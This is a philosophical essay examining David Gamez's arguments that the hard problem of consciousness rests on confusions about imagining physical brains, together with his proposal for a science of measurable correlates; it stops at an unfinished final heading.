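# David Gamez on the hard problem and the metaphysics of consciousness

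## The physical world as something inferred from experience

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why and how conscious experience accompanies physical processes. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in the 1990s and contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a person tells one stimulus from another, combines information, reports mental states or directs attention. The easy problems are difficult in practice, but researchers know roughly what solving them would involve, which is finding a mechanism that does the job. A full account of the mechanisms would still seem to leave experience itself unexplained. In his 1995 article *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, quoted in the forum thread *A potential solution to the hard problem*, Chalmers asked why all this processing does not go on "in the dark", "free of any inner feel".

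David Gamez thinks this question, as philosophers usually pose it, rests on a mistake about brains. He is a senior lecturer in computer science, and his Middlesex University staff page, *Dr David Gamez*, also lists philosophy and psychology among his fields. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David Gamez*, he holds two doctorates from the University of Essex, one in philosophy and one in computing, and wrote his computing thesis while working on a project to build a conscious robot.

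This view is best read as one Gamez held and refined between 2007 and 2019. His book *What We Can Never Know* (2007) has a chapter called "Evidence for the Brain?". In his computing thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), he distinguishes the brain of physics from the brain people see and touch. He took the same line in his Whitehead Lecture at Goldsmiths, *Perception, Causation and the Scientific Study of Human and Machine Consciousness* (2010), and developed it most fully in the book *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018). He restated it with little change in a lecture in Rio de Janeiro, *Understanding and Modelling Consciousness* (2019). Since then he has written mostly about measuring intelligence, though his staff page also mentions a new interpretation of the science of consciousness.

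### From the bubble to the black box

Gamez starts with how things seem before anyone has a theory. A person looks round a room and finds coloured, noisy, smelly things in it, without inferring any of them. Philosophers call this view naive realism. Even a naive realist notices that each person sees only some of the world's objects, from one position, and that other people see different ones. *The Emergence of the Concept of Consciousness*, the second chapter of his 2018 book, describes this as a bubble that each person carries around, centred on the body. Gamez first calls it a "bubble of perception", but because people don't perceive the things in their dreams, he renames it a "bubble of experience". It contains everything present to a person at a time, including colours, sounds, smells and feelings. A bubble is "online" when it follows the surroundings and "offline" in dreams, memories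 and hallucinations. The two can mix, as in his example of hallucinating his dead aunt in a real forest.

In the book's *Endnotes*, Gamez says that no perception happens inside the bubble of experience. The physical brain picks up light from the physical room, but nothing passes from the experienced room to the experienced body. So there is no spectator inside the bubble who would need a bubble of his own.

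The contents of bubbles of experience follow regular patterns, and people explain the patterns by positing things that nobody experiences. Gamez calls these "invisible explanations" and gives examples from both religion and science. Worshippers of the rain god Tlaloc explained rainfall by the moods of an unseen person. Early astronomers set the heavenly bodies in crystalline spheres. Newton posited a force whose workings he could not explain, and later physicists posited X-rays to account for marks on photographic plates. Atoms also count, even though scanning tunnelling microscopes now produce pictures of them, because the viewer experiences the picture and not the atom. People infer such things from their effects in experience, and accept them because they help predict later experiences.

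So far, the argument shows only that the exotic parts of the world are invisible. It takes much more argument to show that tables and brains are invisible too.

Gamez begins with the example of honey, which tastes sweet to him and bitter to an imaginary friend called Zampano, and which changes colour with the light. If the honey itself had all these properties, they would contradict each other. Gamez points out in the endnotes that if one taster were wrong about the honey, nothing could settle which. Galileo and John Locke avoided the contradiction by dividing properties into two classes. Primary qualities, such as size, shape and motion, belong to the honey whether or not anyone is nearby. Secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell, arise when the honey acts on somebody's senses. Locke still agreed with common sense that the shape we experience resembles the shape of the thing,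 but he thought that the sweetness we experience resembles nothing in the honey.

Gamez rejects that link because the brain comes between object and experience. A blow to the head fills the bubble of experience with points of light. Electrodes in the brain evoke sights and sounds, injuries remove parts of the bubble, and drugs alter it. A blow to the liver might have produced the lights instead, but given how things actually are, he concludes that without a brain there would probably be no bubble. He also assumes that brain activity alone is enough for experience. Alva Noë and others think that vivid experience also depends on the body and its surroundings. Gamez leaves that to experiment, but points out that dreams occur with little help from either. If he is right, experiences of shape depend on firing neurons just as experiences of colour do. Both come at the end of the same chain, from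 object to signal to sense organ to nerve to brain. He therefore asks why experiences of shape should resemble their distant origin if experiences of colour do not.

In the 2010 lecture he supported this step with dreams and phantom limbs. A dreamer experiences a body and a place that don't come from the senses, and an amputee may try to step out of bed onto a foot that no longer exists. Gamez inferred that the foot the patient felt before the operation was already a phantom, part of a virtual reality model that the senses normally keep up to date. This inference is hasty, because a brain that can produce the experience of a missing foot may still let a healthy person experience the real one directly. Philosophers call this reply disjunctivism. It is probably the best objection to Gamez, because the rest of his argument depends on treating normal perception in the same way as dreams and phantom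 limbs.

Gamez draws a further reason from physics. Locke's contemporaries could picture atoms as tiny grey balls, so they could still imagine what a world without colour looked like, but nobody can picture a wave-particle or a ten-dimensional superstring.

For Gamez, physical objects are therefore black boxes. They are sources of signals and interact according to the laws of physics, but nobody can inspect them as they are in themselves. This includes brains. He asks the reader to imagine holding a brain, smelling it, licking it and dropping it on a marble worktop, and then to take away every property that came from the senses. This removes its colour, warmth and smell, as well as its size, shape and motion as experienced, and leaves nothing to picture. The soft, reddish-grey brain belongs to the bubble of experience, while the physical brain belongs to what he calls the invisible physical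 world, which people can only infer from experience.

Gamez states this conclusion more strongly in some places than in others, without marking the difference. In the body of the chapter he suspends judgement and grants that nobody can prove that a physical bear differs from the bear in experience. In the summary he calls resemblance unlikely, and in a caption he writes that twentieth-century science "eliminates all resemblance". His argument supports only suspending judgement, because removing the reasons for thinking two things are alike does not give a reason for thinking they are different. Even so, this weaker conclusion means that people cannot simply assume that the brain they picture is the brain that physicists describe.

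Little of this is new, as Gamez acknowledges. In the endnotes he credits Kant with the idea that space and time are forms the mind brings to experience, and compares his own physical world to Kant's "noumenal" world, the world as it is in itself. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's claim in *An Outline of Philosophy* (1927) that physics is mathematical "because we know so little", since physicists can discover only mathematical properties. (Russellian monists later added that the unknown nature of matter is, or underlies, experience.) Kant held that we can't know whether things in themselves are in space and time at all, whereas Russell thought that physicists do learn the structure of what lies behind appearances. Gamez mostly sides with Russell. In the thesis he wrote that one can be completely realistic about quarks and forces while denying that anyone can imagine them.

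### Consciousness as a name for what physics left out

After physicists removed colour and smell from the physical world, people still experienced both but had no place to put them. According to Gamez, the modern word "consciousness" fills that gap. He formally defines consciousness as another name for bubbles of experience, and adds that it includes all the properties scientists removed from the physical world. In the seventeenth century these were the secondary qualities, such as tastes, odours and colours, which Galileo wrote "reside only in the consciousness". When experienced shape, space and time also lost their special standing, the word came to cover the whole bubble. Gamez therefore sees nothing special in "qualia", the philosophers' term for felt qualities such as redness, because if redness counts as one, the experienced length of a table does too.

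In 2019 Gamez split the definition in two. Positively, consciousness is the bubble. Negatively, it is everything in our naive encounters with the world that is non-physical. If consciousness is non-physical by definition, then physicalism, the view that consciousness is wholly physical, is false by definition, and a definition alone shouldn't settle that question. Gamez doesn't seem to want this result. In 2008 he thought it too early to say whether the phenomenal world reduces to the physical one, and in 2010 he told his audience that the distinction had nothing to do with dualism. The definition avoids the problem if it means only that physicists' descriptions leave these properties out, because the things described may still have them.

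Gamez draws historical evidence from the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who observed that the English word "conscious" has had its present range of senses for barely three centuries, that ancient Greek has no equivalent, and that Chinese translators have considerable trouble with it. She thought the word covers a jumble of wakefulness, bodily sensation, sensory experience and attitudes such as believing, and that scientists would do better without it. Gamez accepts her evidence but not her conclusion. He replies that people everywhere have always had bubbles of experience, but needed a special name for them only after physicists had described a world without colours.

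The ancient atomists are a problem for this account. They denied colour and smell to atoms some two thousand years before Galileo, so they too should have needed a word for consciousness. Gamez suggests that they may have had a word that was lost, that they may have thought colours reducible to atoms, or that too few people may have taken atomism seriously enough to work out its consequences. No text supports the first explanation. The second is more plausible, since Lucretius held that the soul itself was made of fine particles. But if the atomists could deny colour to atoms without needing a concept of consciousness, then that denial is not enough to produce the concept. Thinkers must also be convinced that colour cannot be reduced to atoms, and this conviction is very close to the one that makes the hard problem feel hard. The modern concept may therefore have had something like the hard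 problem built into it from the start.

Gamez calls the linguistic evidence suggestive. It is not conclusive, because much besides physics changed in seventeenth-century Europe, but his definition does not depend on the history.

### Evidence from experienced brains

Gamez's case for the role of the brain rests on observations of electrodes, injuries and drugs. By his own account, all these observations took place in somebody's bubble of experience, and the tissue under the electrode was an experienced brain. He uses experienced brains to show that experience depends on brains, then concludes that nobody has ever experienced the brain it depends on. This leaves it unclear what the observations were evidence of.

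Gamez recognized this difficulty early. In a review of his 2007 book *What We Can Never Know*, the composer David Braid reports that the book sorts theories into "stable" and "collapsing" ones and applies these labels to the evidence for the brain. In the 2010 lecture, Gamez called the virtual reality model the only consistent way to build a brain-based theory of consciousness. He also called the model "pretty weird and spooky" and conceded that anyone who accepts it "might want to stop believing in brains".

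Gamez replies by appealing to the predictive success of science. In his thesis he granted that idealism, which in Berkeley's version allows only minds and their ideas, is consistent and cannot be disproved. He set it aside because idealists had built nothing that predicts as well as science does, and because a real stone is a simpler hypothesis than a collection of ideas that God puts into our minds. In 2019 he made the point about prediction more briefly, writing that scientists predict so well that we come to believe the physical world "is really out there".

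This answers the charge of self-refutation. An argument can start from a view of the world and end by correcting it, as when astronomers used observations of a moving sun to conclude that the earth goes round the sun. Gamez can restate his evidence without naive realism. When a scientist has the experience of switching on an electrode, a patient reports flashes of light. The theory keeps the physical brain as a posited thing, connected to both events, that explains why they occur together, just as X-rays explain the marks on a photographic plate.

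The reply is weaker against the idealist, who can use the same equations as rules for how one experience follows another. Both sides then make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them, and the choice is a judgement about which theory is simpler. The realist's theory is simpler in that it gives a single explanation of why the motorbike is still in the garage when nobody is looking and why two people who open the door agree about it, whereas the idealist has to write both facts into the rules.

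Gamez's list of invisible explanations also includes some that were later abandoned or replaced. The crystalline spheres accounted for the regular movements of the heavens, but astronomers gave them up. Curved spacetime replaced Newton's gravitational force, although his equations survive as a good approximation. The success of brain science is therefore a good reason to believe that something has the organisation neuroscientists describe, but a weaker reason to believe any further account of what that thing is.

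Other philosophers refuse to derive either the physical or the phenomenal from the other. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) draws on Thompson, Velmans and Bitbol for the view that each has a kind of primacy, and that a fundamental description of nature should put them on an equal footing. Gamez also wrote in 2008 that he gave the two worlds equal importance. But he still needs the chain that runs from object through brain to experience, and that chain creates the circle.

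### What the car keeps of the road

Prediction can support belief in physical brains only if measurements made within experience carry information about what lies outside it. Gamez could have made more use here of an example in his chapter, in which a computer drives a car. Cameras, lasers and GPS update voltages in the computer's memory, and a program uses these voltages to control the steering and brakes. The voltage pattern that encodes a bend is not itself curved, nor does the pattern that encodes the car's motion move. Gamez concludes that a system can deal successfully with a world that its inner states do not resemble at all.

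The lesson is right but leaves out what the voltages must do. An encoding *f* takes a state of the road, *r*, to a pattern of voltages, *f(r)*, and it must give different voltages for two states of the road that call for different steering. The program may also predict how the road ahead will change over the next tenth of a second, from *r* to *T(r)*, by applying a rule *U* to its memory. The prediction is good only if *U(f(r))* is close to *f(T(r))*. In other words, encoding and then calculating must give nearly the same result as waiting and then encoding. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves operations in this way a homomorphism.

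If the car takes two bends at 20 metres per second, one with a radius of 100 metres and the other with a radius of 50, its sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared on the first bend and 8 on the second, since sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius. No voltage in the memory is curved, but the program's commands must still reflect that ratio, or the car will leave the road.

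So people can know a good deal about the structure of the physical world even if their experience does not resemble it. Gamez accepts this in places. In a footnote to the thesis he denied that his view amounts to scepticism, arguing that experienced space does represent physical space, although people have no picture of physical space itself. Elsewhere he overstates his case. "We have no idea what the physical world is like," he told the 2010 audience, and in 2018 he wrote that neural encoding transforms size, shape and motion "beyond all recognition". Yet in the 2010 lecture he also reported that researchers had used brain scans to predict which unfamiliar images people were looking at, which would have been impossible if the encoding had scrambled the images past recovery.

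His treatment of number has the same fault. Locke counted number among the primary qualities, but Gamez, in the endnotes, removes it from the list. He argues that because a ball weighs 7.3 kilos or 16.1 pounds, the mass belongs to the ball but the number does not. But a ball of twice the mass weighs 14.6 kilos or 32.2 pounds, and the ratio is 2 in both units. Ratios stay the same when the units change, and a suitable encoding can preserve them between the road and the voltage.

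The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies that perception preserves even this much. In ISPR's *You’re an ‘avatar in a VR game,’ scientist claims* (2026), he argues from evolutionary game theory that natural selection favours senses that improve fitness, and that these do not preserve the structure of reality. He puts the chance that he sees a rock because there is a rock at exactly zero. If Gamez accepted this, he could no longer use scanners and electrodes as sources of information about physical brains. The car example gives him no reason to accept it, since a controller built only to stay on the road can ignore the colour of the verge but must preserve the relations it needs to stay on the road.

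The example makes the structural view look stronger than it is, because an engineer can look at both the road and the voltages and compare them. Nobody can step outside their bubble of experience to compare it with the physical world, so the claim that experience preserves structure rests on success in prediction and action.

An old objection to Russell also applies to Gamez. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit any given structure. Saying only that the physical world has a certain structure therefore says little more than how many things it contains. Gamez could answer that his black boxes send signals to one another, and that these signals single out particular relations from all the merely possible ones. But he would then have to accept that people can know about causation among the black boxes, while Kant, whom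 he names as a forerunner, allowed knowledge of causes only within the world of appearances.

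## Why Gamez thinks the hard problem rests on a confusion

If nobody has ever experienced a physical brain, nobody can picture one either. Gamez thinks philosophers forget this when they ask how a brain could produce the colour red. In *The Philosophy and Science of Consciousness*, the third chapter of his 2018 book, he quotes Colin McGinn's 1989 question, "How can technicolour phenomenology arise from soggy grey matter?", alongside Thomas Metzinger's reply from 2000, "The brain is not gray. The brain is colorless." Metzinger complained that researchers had repeated the question for years and that almost none of them had seen the trap in it.

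Gamez bases his diagnosis on that reply. He describes a philosopher who imagines a grey brain, then imagines red, but cannot see how the brain could cause or be the red. But the philosopher's imagined brain is as much an experience as the red. He has failed to connect two of his own experiences, and he has learned nothing about the physical brain. In his 2010 lecture, Gamez called this "smuggling in" an experienced brain under the name of the physical one.

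He is right about the armchair exercise. But besides the puzzle about colour, McGinn asks how millions of neurons, none of them aware of anything, could add up to awareness, and why brains differ so much in this respect from kidneys. Neither question depends on picturing the brain as grey. Metzinger's correction may even make things worse, because a reader who wonders how colour could come from grey matter is unlikely to be less puzzled on hearing that the matter has no colour at all.

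### Why we can picture the way from smoke to tumour

Gamez bases this diagnosis on a theory of imagination. He treats imagining as an offline bubble of experience, which people fill by recombining parts of what they have already experienced. Someone who has seen pigs and pianos can imagine a pig playing the piano, but the Aztecs probably never did. Because nobody can imagine an entirely new property, people can picture a brain that is blue or made of cheese, but not the physical brain.

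Gamez thinks an explanation satisfies us intuitively when we can visualise its intermediate steps, and he uses lung cancer as an example. On separate occasions, a scientist has experiences of cigarette smoke, mutating DNA, unregulated cell growth and tumours. She observes that some of these follow others, but only two at a time, and never sees the whole sequence. She then connects the pairs in her imagination and visualises the sequence from the cigarette to the tumour. She doesn't need to know what smoke is like in itself. It is enough that smoke appears in her experience when there is smoke in the physical world, and the same applies to the DNA and the tumour.

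One could object that if the look of smoke can stand in for physical smoke, the look of a brain should be able to stand in for a physical brain. Gamez doesn't raise this objection, but he could reasonably answer that everything in the cancer story is physical and has a stand-in, so the order of the stand-ins can match the order of the things themselves. When someone asks how a brain state relates to an experience of red, only the brain state has a stand-in, because the red is itself what needs explaining. A picture of a brain next to a patch of red can therefore show that the two occur together, but it can't show any steps between them.

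### Three hard problems

In the book's conclusion, Gamez lists three hard problems of consciousness, where Chalmers had one. First, people cannot imagine how experience relates to the invisible physical brain. Second, they find it difficult to imagine how experiences of brains, such as the sight of a scan, relate to other experiences, such as feeling cold. Third, there are brute regularities between consciousness and the physical world, which scientists can describe but cannot explain by anything deeper.

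Gamez tries to dissolve the puzzle about the invisible brain. He argues that people will never be able to picture its link to consciousness, but he takes this as a fact about imagination, not about the link. He expects practice to remove the difficulty with brains as we experience them, and he accepts the brute regularities.

Gamez illustrates what he means by practice with an ice cube. A man wears a device that displays his brain activity on a screen. Someone puts an ice cube in his left hand, and he memorises the pattern that appears, *p1*. Later he sees *p1* with no ice cube in his hand and imagines the cold. He has learnt to go from an experience of a brain to another experience, much as people learn to go from the sight of a lemon to its taste. Gamez thinks this transition feels impossible now only because so few people have had the chance to learn it.

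In the endnotes, Gamez admits that his example is simplified. A screen showing the man's whole brain state would include both conscious and unconscious activity, so it would take many experiments to isolate the part that goes with his experience of cold. Some of the activity shown would go with his experience of looking at the screen. Human memory is also probably too limited to hold all the details of a complex pattern.

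Gamez then turns to the Antipodeans, an imaginary people from Richard Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* who developed neurology before any other science and constantly talk about their nerves. When a child heads for a hot stove, his mother shouts that he will stimulate his C-fibres. An Antipodean shown a visual illusion remarks that it makes neuronic bundle G-14 quiver. Gamez thinks such people would find it easy to imagine how activity in G-14 goes with an experience of a red rectangle.

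They probably would, but it isn't clear that this would make them any less puzzled. People on the coast knew for centuries that the highest tides come at full and new moon, and a fisherman could easily go from imagining the moon to imagining the water. But he didn't know why the two went together until Newton explained it. The man with the ice cube is in the same position. By Gamez's own test, an explanation satisfies us when we can visualise the steps in between, and there are no steps between *p1* and the cold.

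Rorty's own use of the story supports the same conclusion. In his book, philosophers from Earth visit the Antipodeans and argue over whether they have sensations as well as neural states. The Antipodeans had never asked, because they had no concept of a mind. Rorty thought the argument was empty. But if he was right, the fault lay in the concept of a mind, and Gamez can't say that, because he thinks bubbles of experience are real.

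### Boyle's law and the bottom of physics

Gamez also asks how or why activity in the physical brain goes with experience at all, a question that practice would not answer. He answers that the two may simply go together.

The idea is easiest to see with Boyle's law, which turned out not to be brute. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature obey *PV = k*, where *k* is a constant. If three litres of gas are squeezed into one, the pressure triples. The law describes how gases behave but doesn't explain why. Daniel Bernoulli explained it in 1738 by treating a gas as a collection of tiny moving bodies.

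In modern notation, a molecule of mass *m* flies back and forth at speed *v* between the end walls of a box of length *L*. It hits the same wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds, and each bounce changes its momentum by 2*mv*, so the average force on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. Dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, and the area times *L* is the volume, so *P = mv*²/*V*, or *PV = mv*². Adding more molecules moving in all directions changes the constant but not the form of the equation. At a constant temperature the average of *v*² stays the same, so *PV* is constant, which is Boyle's law.

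Explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists explain gases by molecules, molecules by atoms, and atoms by elementary wave-particles, or perhaps by superstrings. According to Gamez, they can describe how the most basic entities behave but not why they behave that way. He expects the science of consciousness to reach the same limit, with mathematical theories linking brain states to experiences (he calls them c-theories) and no further reason why the links hold. He writes that genuine brute regularities "are not problems at all", which seems inconsistent with his listing them as a hard problem nine chapters later.

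Calling a regularity "brute", meaning that nothing deeper explains it, is provisional and can be wrong. Gamez remarks in the endnotes that the behaviour of atoms and molecules was itself once a brute starting point. In the book's fifth chapter, *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, he concedes that it might be impossible to tell whether a theory describes a genuine brute regularity.

He used to be more hopeful. In his thesis, Gamez (2008) used the story of Boyle and Bernoulli as a model for consciousness research, in which precise predictions would come first and an explanation might follow. He did rule out one kind of explanation, arguing that a brain state can't cause an experience that occurs at exactly the same moment, because a cause comes before its effect. Ten years later, he mentions Boyle's law only in an endnote, as an example of a law that wasn't brute. He also says that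 the imaginative story is "bound" to have a gap in it, however much data scientists gather.

### "Pseudo problem"

In his thesis, Gamez separated the "hard" problem from the "real" one. The hard problem was the attempt to get red out of the brain as we experience it, which he said nobody would ever solve because imagination doesn't apply. The real problem was how experience is connected with physical neurons. In his 2010 lecture, he more bluntly called the hard problem a "pseudo problem" and said that scientists could describe the real one mathematically, although nobody could imagine it.

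In his 2018 book, Gamez replaces the "real problem" with three hard problems, and he no longer denies that there is something hard about consciousness. But he also writes in the book's conclusion that philosophical problems about consciousness can only be exposed as pseudo problems, left undecided or set aside by assumption, and a note includes the hard problem among them. A year later, in Rio de Janeiro, he again called it a pseudo problem and a "mistaken attempt" to learn about the physical world by comparing experiences.

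Gamez's harsher verdict depends on what he takes the hard problem to be. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, still words it as a question of why and how, which doesn't require anyone to picture a brain. That question is much closer to what Gamez called the real problem in 2010 than to the thought exercise, although Chalmers would learn from a mathematical description only which experience goes with which brain state, not why any experience does. So Gamez has shown that a popular way of dramatising the hard problem is confused, but the problem itself reappears in his book as the question about brute regularities.

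### Replacing neurons with chips

Gamez distrusts imagination, and so means to exclude arguments such as Chalmers's that a silicon brain could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before throughout. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, then experience must have either vanished suddenly, when one particular neuron was replaced, or faded along the way. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only washed-out pink and sincerely insist on seeing bright red, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experience would stay.

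Gamez replies that the argument assumes we can imagine how experience relates to the brain, which he says we can't. He adds that brains can be sensitive to single spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, so replacing even one neuron might change an experience. This second reply doesn't work as it stands, because the chips in the thought experiment send the same spikes at the same times. Replacing a neuron with a chip could then change an experience only if the material mattered, which is the point in dispute.

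In his thesis, Gamez gave a better reply, arguing that nobody could detect the loss, including the patient. John Searle had suggested that the patient might hear himself claim to see things while knowing inwardly that he didn't. Gamez answered that a patient who knew this could remember it and report it later, which would be a change in behaviour, and under the terms of the thought experiment his behaviour must stay the same. To show that people can be badly wrong about their own experience, Gamez pointed to Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients insist that they can see.

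In the 2018 book he turned this into a methodological rule that scientists can trust reports of experience only from brains they have already assumed to be conscious. The rule excludes a "freak neuro-silicon hybrid".

The rule is sensible, but it shows only that the experiment wouldn't settle the matter. It gives no reason to think Chalmers is wrong about what would happen. Anton's syndrome is weak evidence too, because those patients can't find their way round a room, whereas Chalmers's patient can do everything he did before. The ban on imagination mostly doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which depends on whether a rational person could be so thoroughly mistaken about his own experience. One can consider that without picturing neurons.

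Gamez's claim that nobody can compare an experience with the physical brain also undermines his own case against the view that an experience is the brain state that goes with it. He objects that it makes little sense to identify something colourful, noisy and smelly with something invisible, silent and odourless, but this objection depends on making that comparison. And "colourless", like "non-physical" in his definition of consciousness, may only mark what physicists leave out, which doesn't rule out the identity. In his conclusion, Gamez grants that the identity would answer our questions about why the two go together, but replies that assuming the experience to be a teapot would answer them just as easily. The teapot comparison is unfair because changes in what a person experiences go with changes in their brain, not with changes in a teapot.

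### Why should it matter only here?

Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists use Einstein's equations to explain why Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Few people feel that our inability to picture spacetime leaves a hard problem of gravity. If the hard problem of consciousness came only from our inability to picture something, we should find similar problems throughout physics.

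Gamez could answer that gravity once posed such a problem, until people accepted Newton's theory because its predictions succeeded. Perhaps the same will happen with consciousness once there are good c-theories. On this view, nobody should expect a theory of consciousness to feel satisfying. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam likewise sets aside whether a theory could dispel the sense of mystery, to ask how researchers could get a reliable theory.

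But the physical explanations don't depend on pictures. A reader who pictures nothing can still follow every step of the derivation of Boyle's law above. Given the molecules and their motion, the law has to hold. Nobody has a derivation that starts with neurons firing and ends with the experience of red, and that is a different problem from lacking a picture. Gamez can reply that a c-theory would supply one, since the experience would follow from the firing together with the theory. That is true, but the theory would then contain the link that people wanted explained.

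Whether calling the regularities "brute" is an answer therefore depends on what they turn out to be like. Adding something basic to physics has a good precedent. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) compares Chalmers with James Clerk Maxwell, who saw that the world has more kinds of properties than Newton's mechanics included. Maxwell's additions were justified because a handful of equations described electricity, magnetism and light. In 1959 the physicalist J. J. C. Smart doubted that sensations could be added in a similar way. He objected that basic laws concern simple things, and that a law tying a sensation to a particular arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything else in science.

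Gamez says he has no idea which kind of brute regularity to expect. The regularities might link some new physical property to "atoms" of experience, or widespread patterns of brain activity to complex experiences. Simple laws of the first kind would answer the question as well as physicists ever answer such questions. Laws of the second kind would be open to Smart's objection. Gamez is therefore declining to answer the question for now, which is respectable but doesn't show that the question is confused.

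It may also be too early to give up on explaining consciousness. In *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, Baetu (2023) argues that three tests Chalmers has used to set consciousness apart from everything else in the life sciences all fail. One is that consciousness isn't defined by a function, so finding a mechanism that performs a function wouldn't explain it. Baetu replies that the redness of sunburnt skin probably has no function either, and increased blood flow explains it perfectly well.

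Another test is that someone who has explained everything the brain does can still ask why experience accompanies it. Baetu answers that immunologists in the 1960s could explain gene regulation and protein synthesis and still ask why sunburn accompanied them, and that later research found the mechanism. Chalmers's remaining test is that experience gives us first-person data, which are not about how any system functions. Baetu compares a patient who scores pain from 0 to 10 with a clinician who scores the redness of skin on a four-point scale. Both are judging how things seem. People have to compare their scores to discover that ratings of redness agree reliably and ratings of pain often don't, so nobody could have known beforehand which data were purely subjective.

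Baetu says that none of this proves that consciousness has a mechanistic explanation. But if he is right, nobody can justifiably rule one out in advance, including Chalmers and Gamez, who says there is "bound to be a gap".

Chalmers could, however, use Gamez's own distinction to resist the sunburn example. Blood flow explains why the skin reflects light differently, but not the red that the clinician sees, which Galileo had already placed in the observer rather than the skin.

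## A science of correlates without a metaphysical theory

Gamez advises researchers to measure both brains and experiences and look for mathematical relationships between the measurements, instead of trying to imagine how the two are related. Measuring the brain is mostly a technical problem. Measuring experience is harder, because nobody can observe another person's experience.

### From a report to an equation

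Researchers therefore have to rely on behaviour. In *The Measurement of Consciousness*, the fourth chapter of his 2018 book, Gamez uses the term "c-report" for any behaviour that people interpret as a report about someone's consciousness. Examples include speech, pressing a button, and betting money on what one has seen. Lying motionless also counts, as a report of no consciousness.

Ordinary speech is too slow to describe a momentary conscious state. Gamez asks the reader to describe what they are conscious of when a clock reaches 23:00:00.000. By the first word, that experience has gone and the reader is conscious of the word instead. He suggests having the subject stare at a cross, then replacing it with a picture for 200 milliseconds, long enough to see the picture but too short for the eyes to move. The experimenter asks one yes-or-no question, then resets everything and repeats the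 procedure with a different question. Over many trials, the answers build up a detailed description of a single state, provided the subject returns to the same state each time, which Gamez admits never quite happens. The description must also be in a formal notation, because a phrase like "a sort of reddish glow" cannot be used in an equation.

The experimenter then looks for the correlate of that state, which Gamez calls a CC set. This is the smallest set of physical structures that is present exactly when the conscious state is present. The smallest set is hard to identify because when a pattern of firing neurons accompanies an experience, so does the blood around them. To show that the firing is enough by itself, an experimenter would have to test firing with blood, firing without blood, blood without firing, and neither. Four candidate structures give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024.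 Many of these cannot be tested, since a brain without blood no longer works normally. Gamez concludes that finding every member of a CC set this way will be difficult or impossible.

There are also far too many conscious states to list their correlates one by one. Gamez therefore wants a compact c-theory that works in both directions, from a description of a brain state to a description of the experience and back. In *Predictions and Deductions about Consciousness*, Gamez (2018) explains how to test one. Suppose a woman looks at a screen and reports a red rectangle. Researchers turn her report into a formal description of the shape, its colour and its position. They use the c-theory to predict a pattern of neural firing from this description, then compare the prediction with a recording of her brain. If the two match, the theory has passed for this one experience; if not, the researchers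 should revise or discard it. They can also start from the recording, use the theory to predict what she is experiencing, and ask her whether the prediction is right.

Gamez offers a made-up equation for an even simpler experience, a single point of red light. It relates a neuron's firing rate *r*, in spikes per second, to the intensity *i* of the light by ln *r* = 2*i*. If the woman's report gives an intensity of 1.5, then ln *r* is 3 and the neuron should be firing about 20 times a second. If an electrode measures only 7, that counts against the theory, because a rate of 7 should correspond to an intensity of 0.97.

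But to arrive at an intensity of 1.5, someone has to choose a rule for turning her words or button presses into a number, and after a failed prediction they could change that rule instead of the theory. Physicists have the same freedom with temperature scales, but they can compare thermometers that work on different principles, whereas every measure of experience depends on reports. Gamez acknowledges that the method for converting reports into numbers needs more work.

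### Six assumptions

All this assumes that the woman's report is connected to her experience. Gamez thinks nobody can prove that it is. He includes a short computer program that responds "Yes" to the question "Are you conscious?" and also responds that it is a kitten. Nobody would believe either response, but a sceptic can raise the same doubt about any human being.

Gamez therefore begins with a "platinum standard system", a physical system that researchers assume is conscious at least some of the time. He takes the name from the platinum-iridium bar that was once the working standard for the metre. People compared other lengths with the bar but had nothing to check the bar against. The analogy makes the assumption look safer than it is. If "one metre" means the length of the bar, the bar must be a metre long, but choosing a brain as the standard doesn't make it conscious.

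His framework has six main assumptions, which he numbers A1 to A6. The first two apply only during experiments on consciousness.

| | In plain words | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | What a platinum standard system reports varies with what it experiences. | Reports might have nothing to do with experience. |
| A2 | It could, in principle, report everything it experiences. | Some experience might be beyond report. |
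| A3 | By natural law, physically identical systems have indistinguishable experiences. | One person's red might be another's turquoise. |
| A4 | The normally functioning adult human brain is a platinum standard system. | Other people might be zombies, with no experience at all. |
| A5 | Every physical change has purely physical causes (causal closure). | This raises the problem that A6 addresses. |
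| A6 | The CC set causes the reports. | Reports must be about consciousness even though only physical things cause them. |

The assumption about colour needs more support than Gamez gives it. Two people who learned the word "red" from the same poppies will both call a poppy red, even if one of them experiences what the other would call turquoise. A3 rules this out for physically identical brains, but no two people have identical brains. Gamez says that if A3 holds, similar brains will have similar experiences, and he uses this to generalize from his own brain to everyone else's. This doesn't follow from A3, because in some physical systems, such as a double pendulum, a tiny difference at the start soon makes a large difference to the motion. It is reasonable to assume that similar brains have similar experiences, but Gamez should list this as a further assumption.

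Gamez writes that these sceptical problems "cannot be solved" and that his assumptions only neutralise them, so researchers can call their results true only given the assumptions. This concession is limited, because researchers who find that a firing pattern goes with reports of red have still found a correlation between brains and reports, whatever the truth about zombies. They need the assumptions to infer a correlation between brains and experiences.

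In *The measurement of consciousness*, an earlier version of the framework, Gamez (2014) noted that many of the difficulties would disappear if researchers assumed that consciousness is entirely physical or functional. He rejected this assumption because researchers would lose the neutrality between theories that makes the search for correlates attractive. He added that scientists who reject his framework still need another explanation of how anyone can measure consciousness.

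### How neutral is it?

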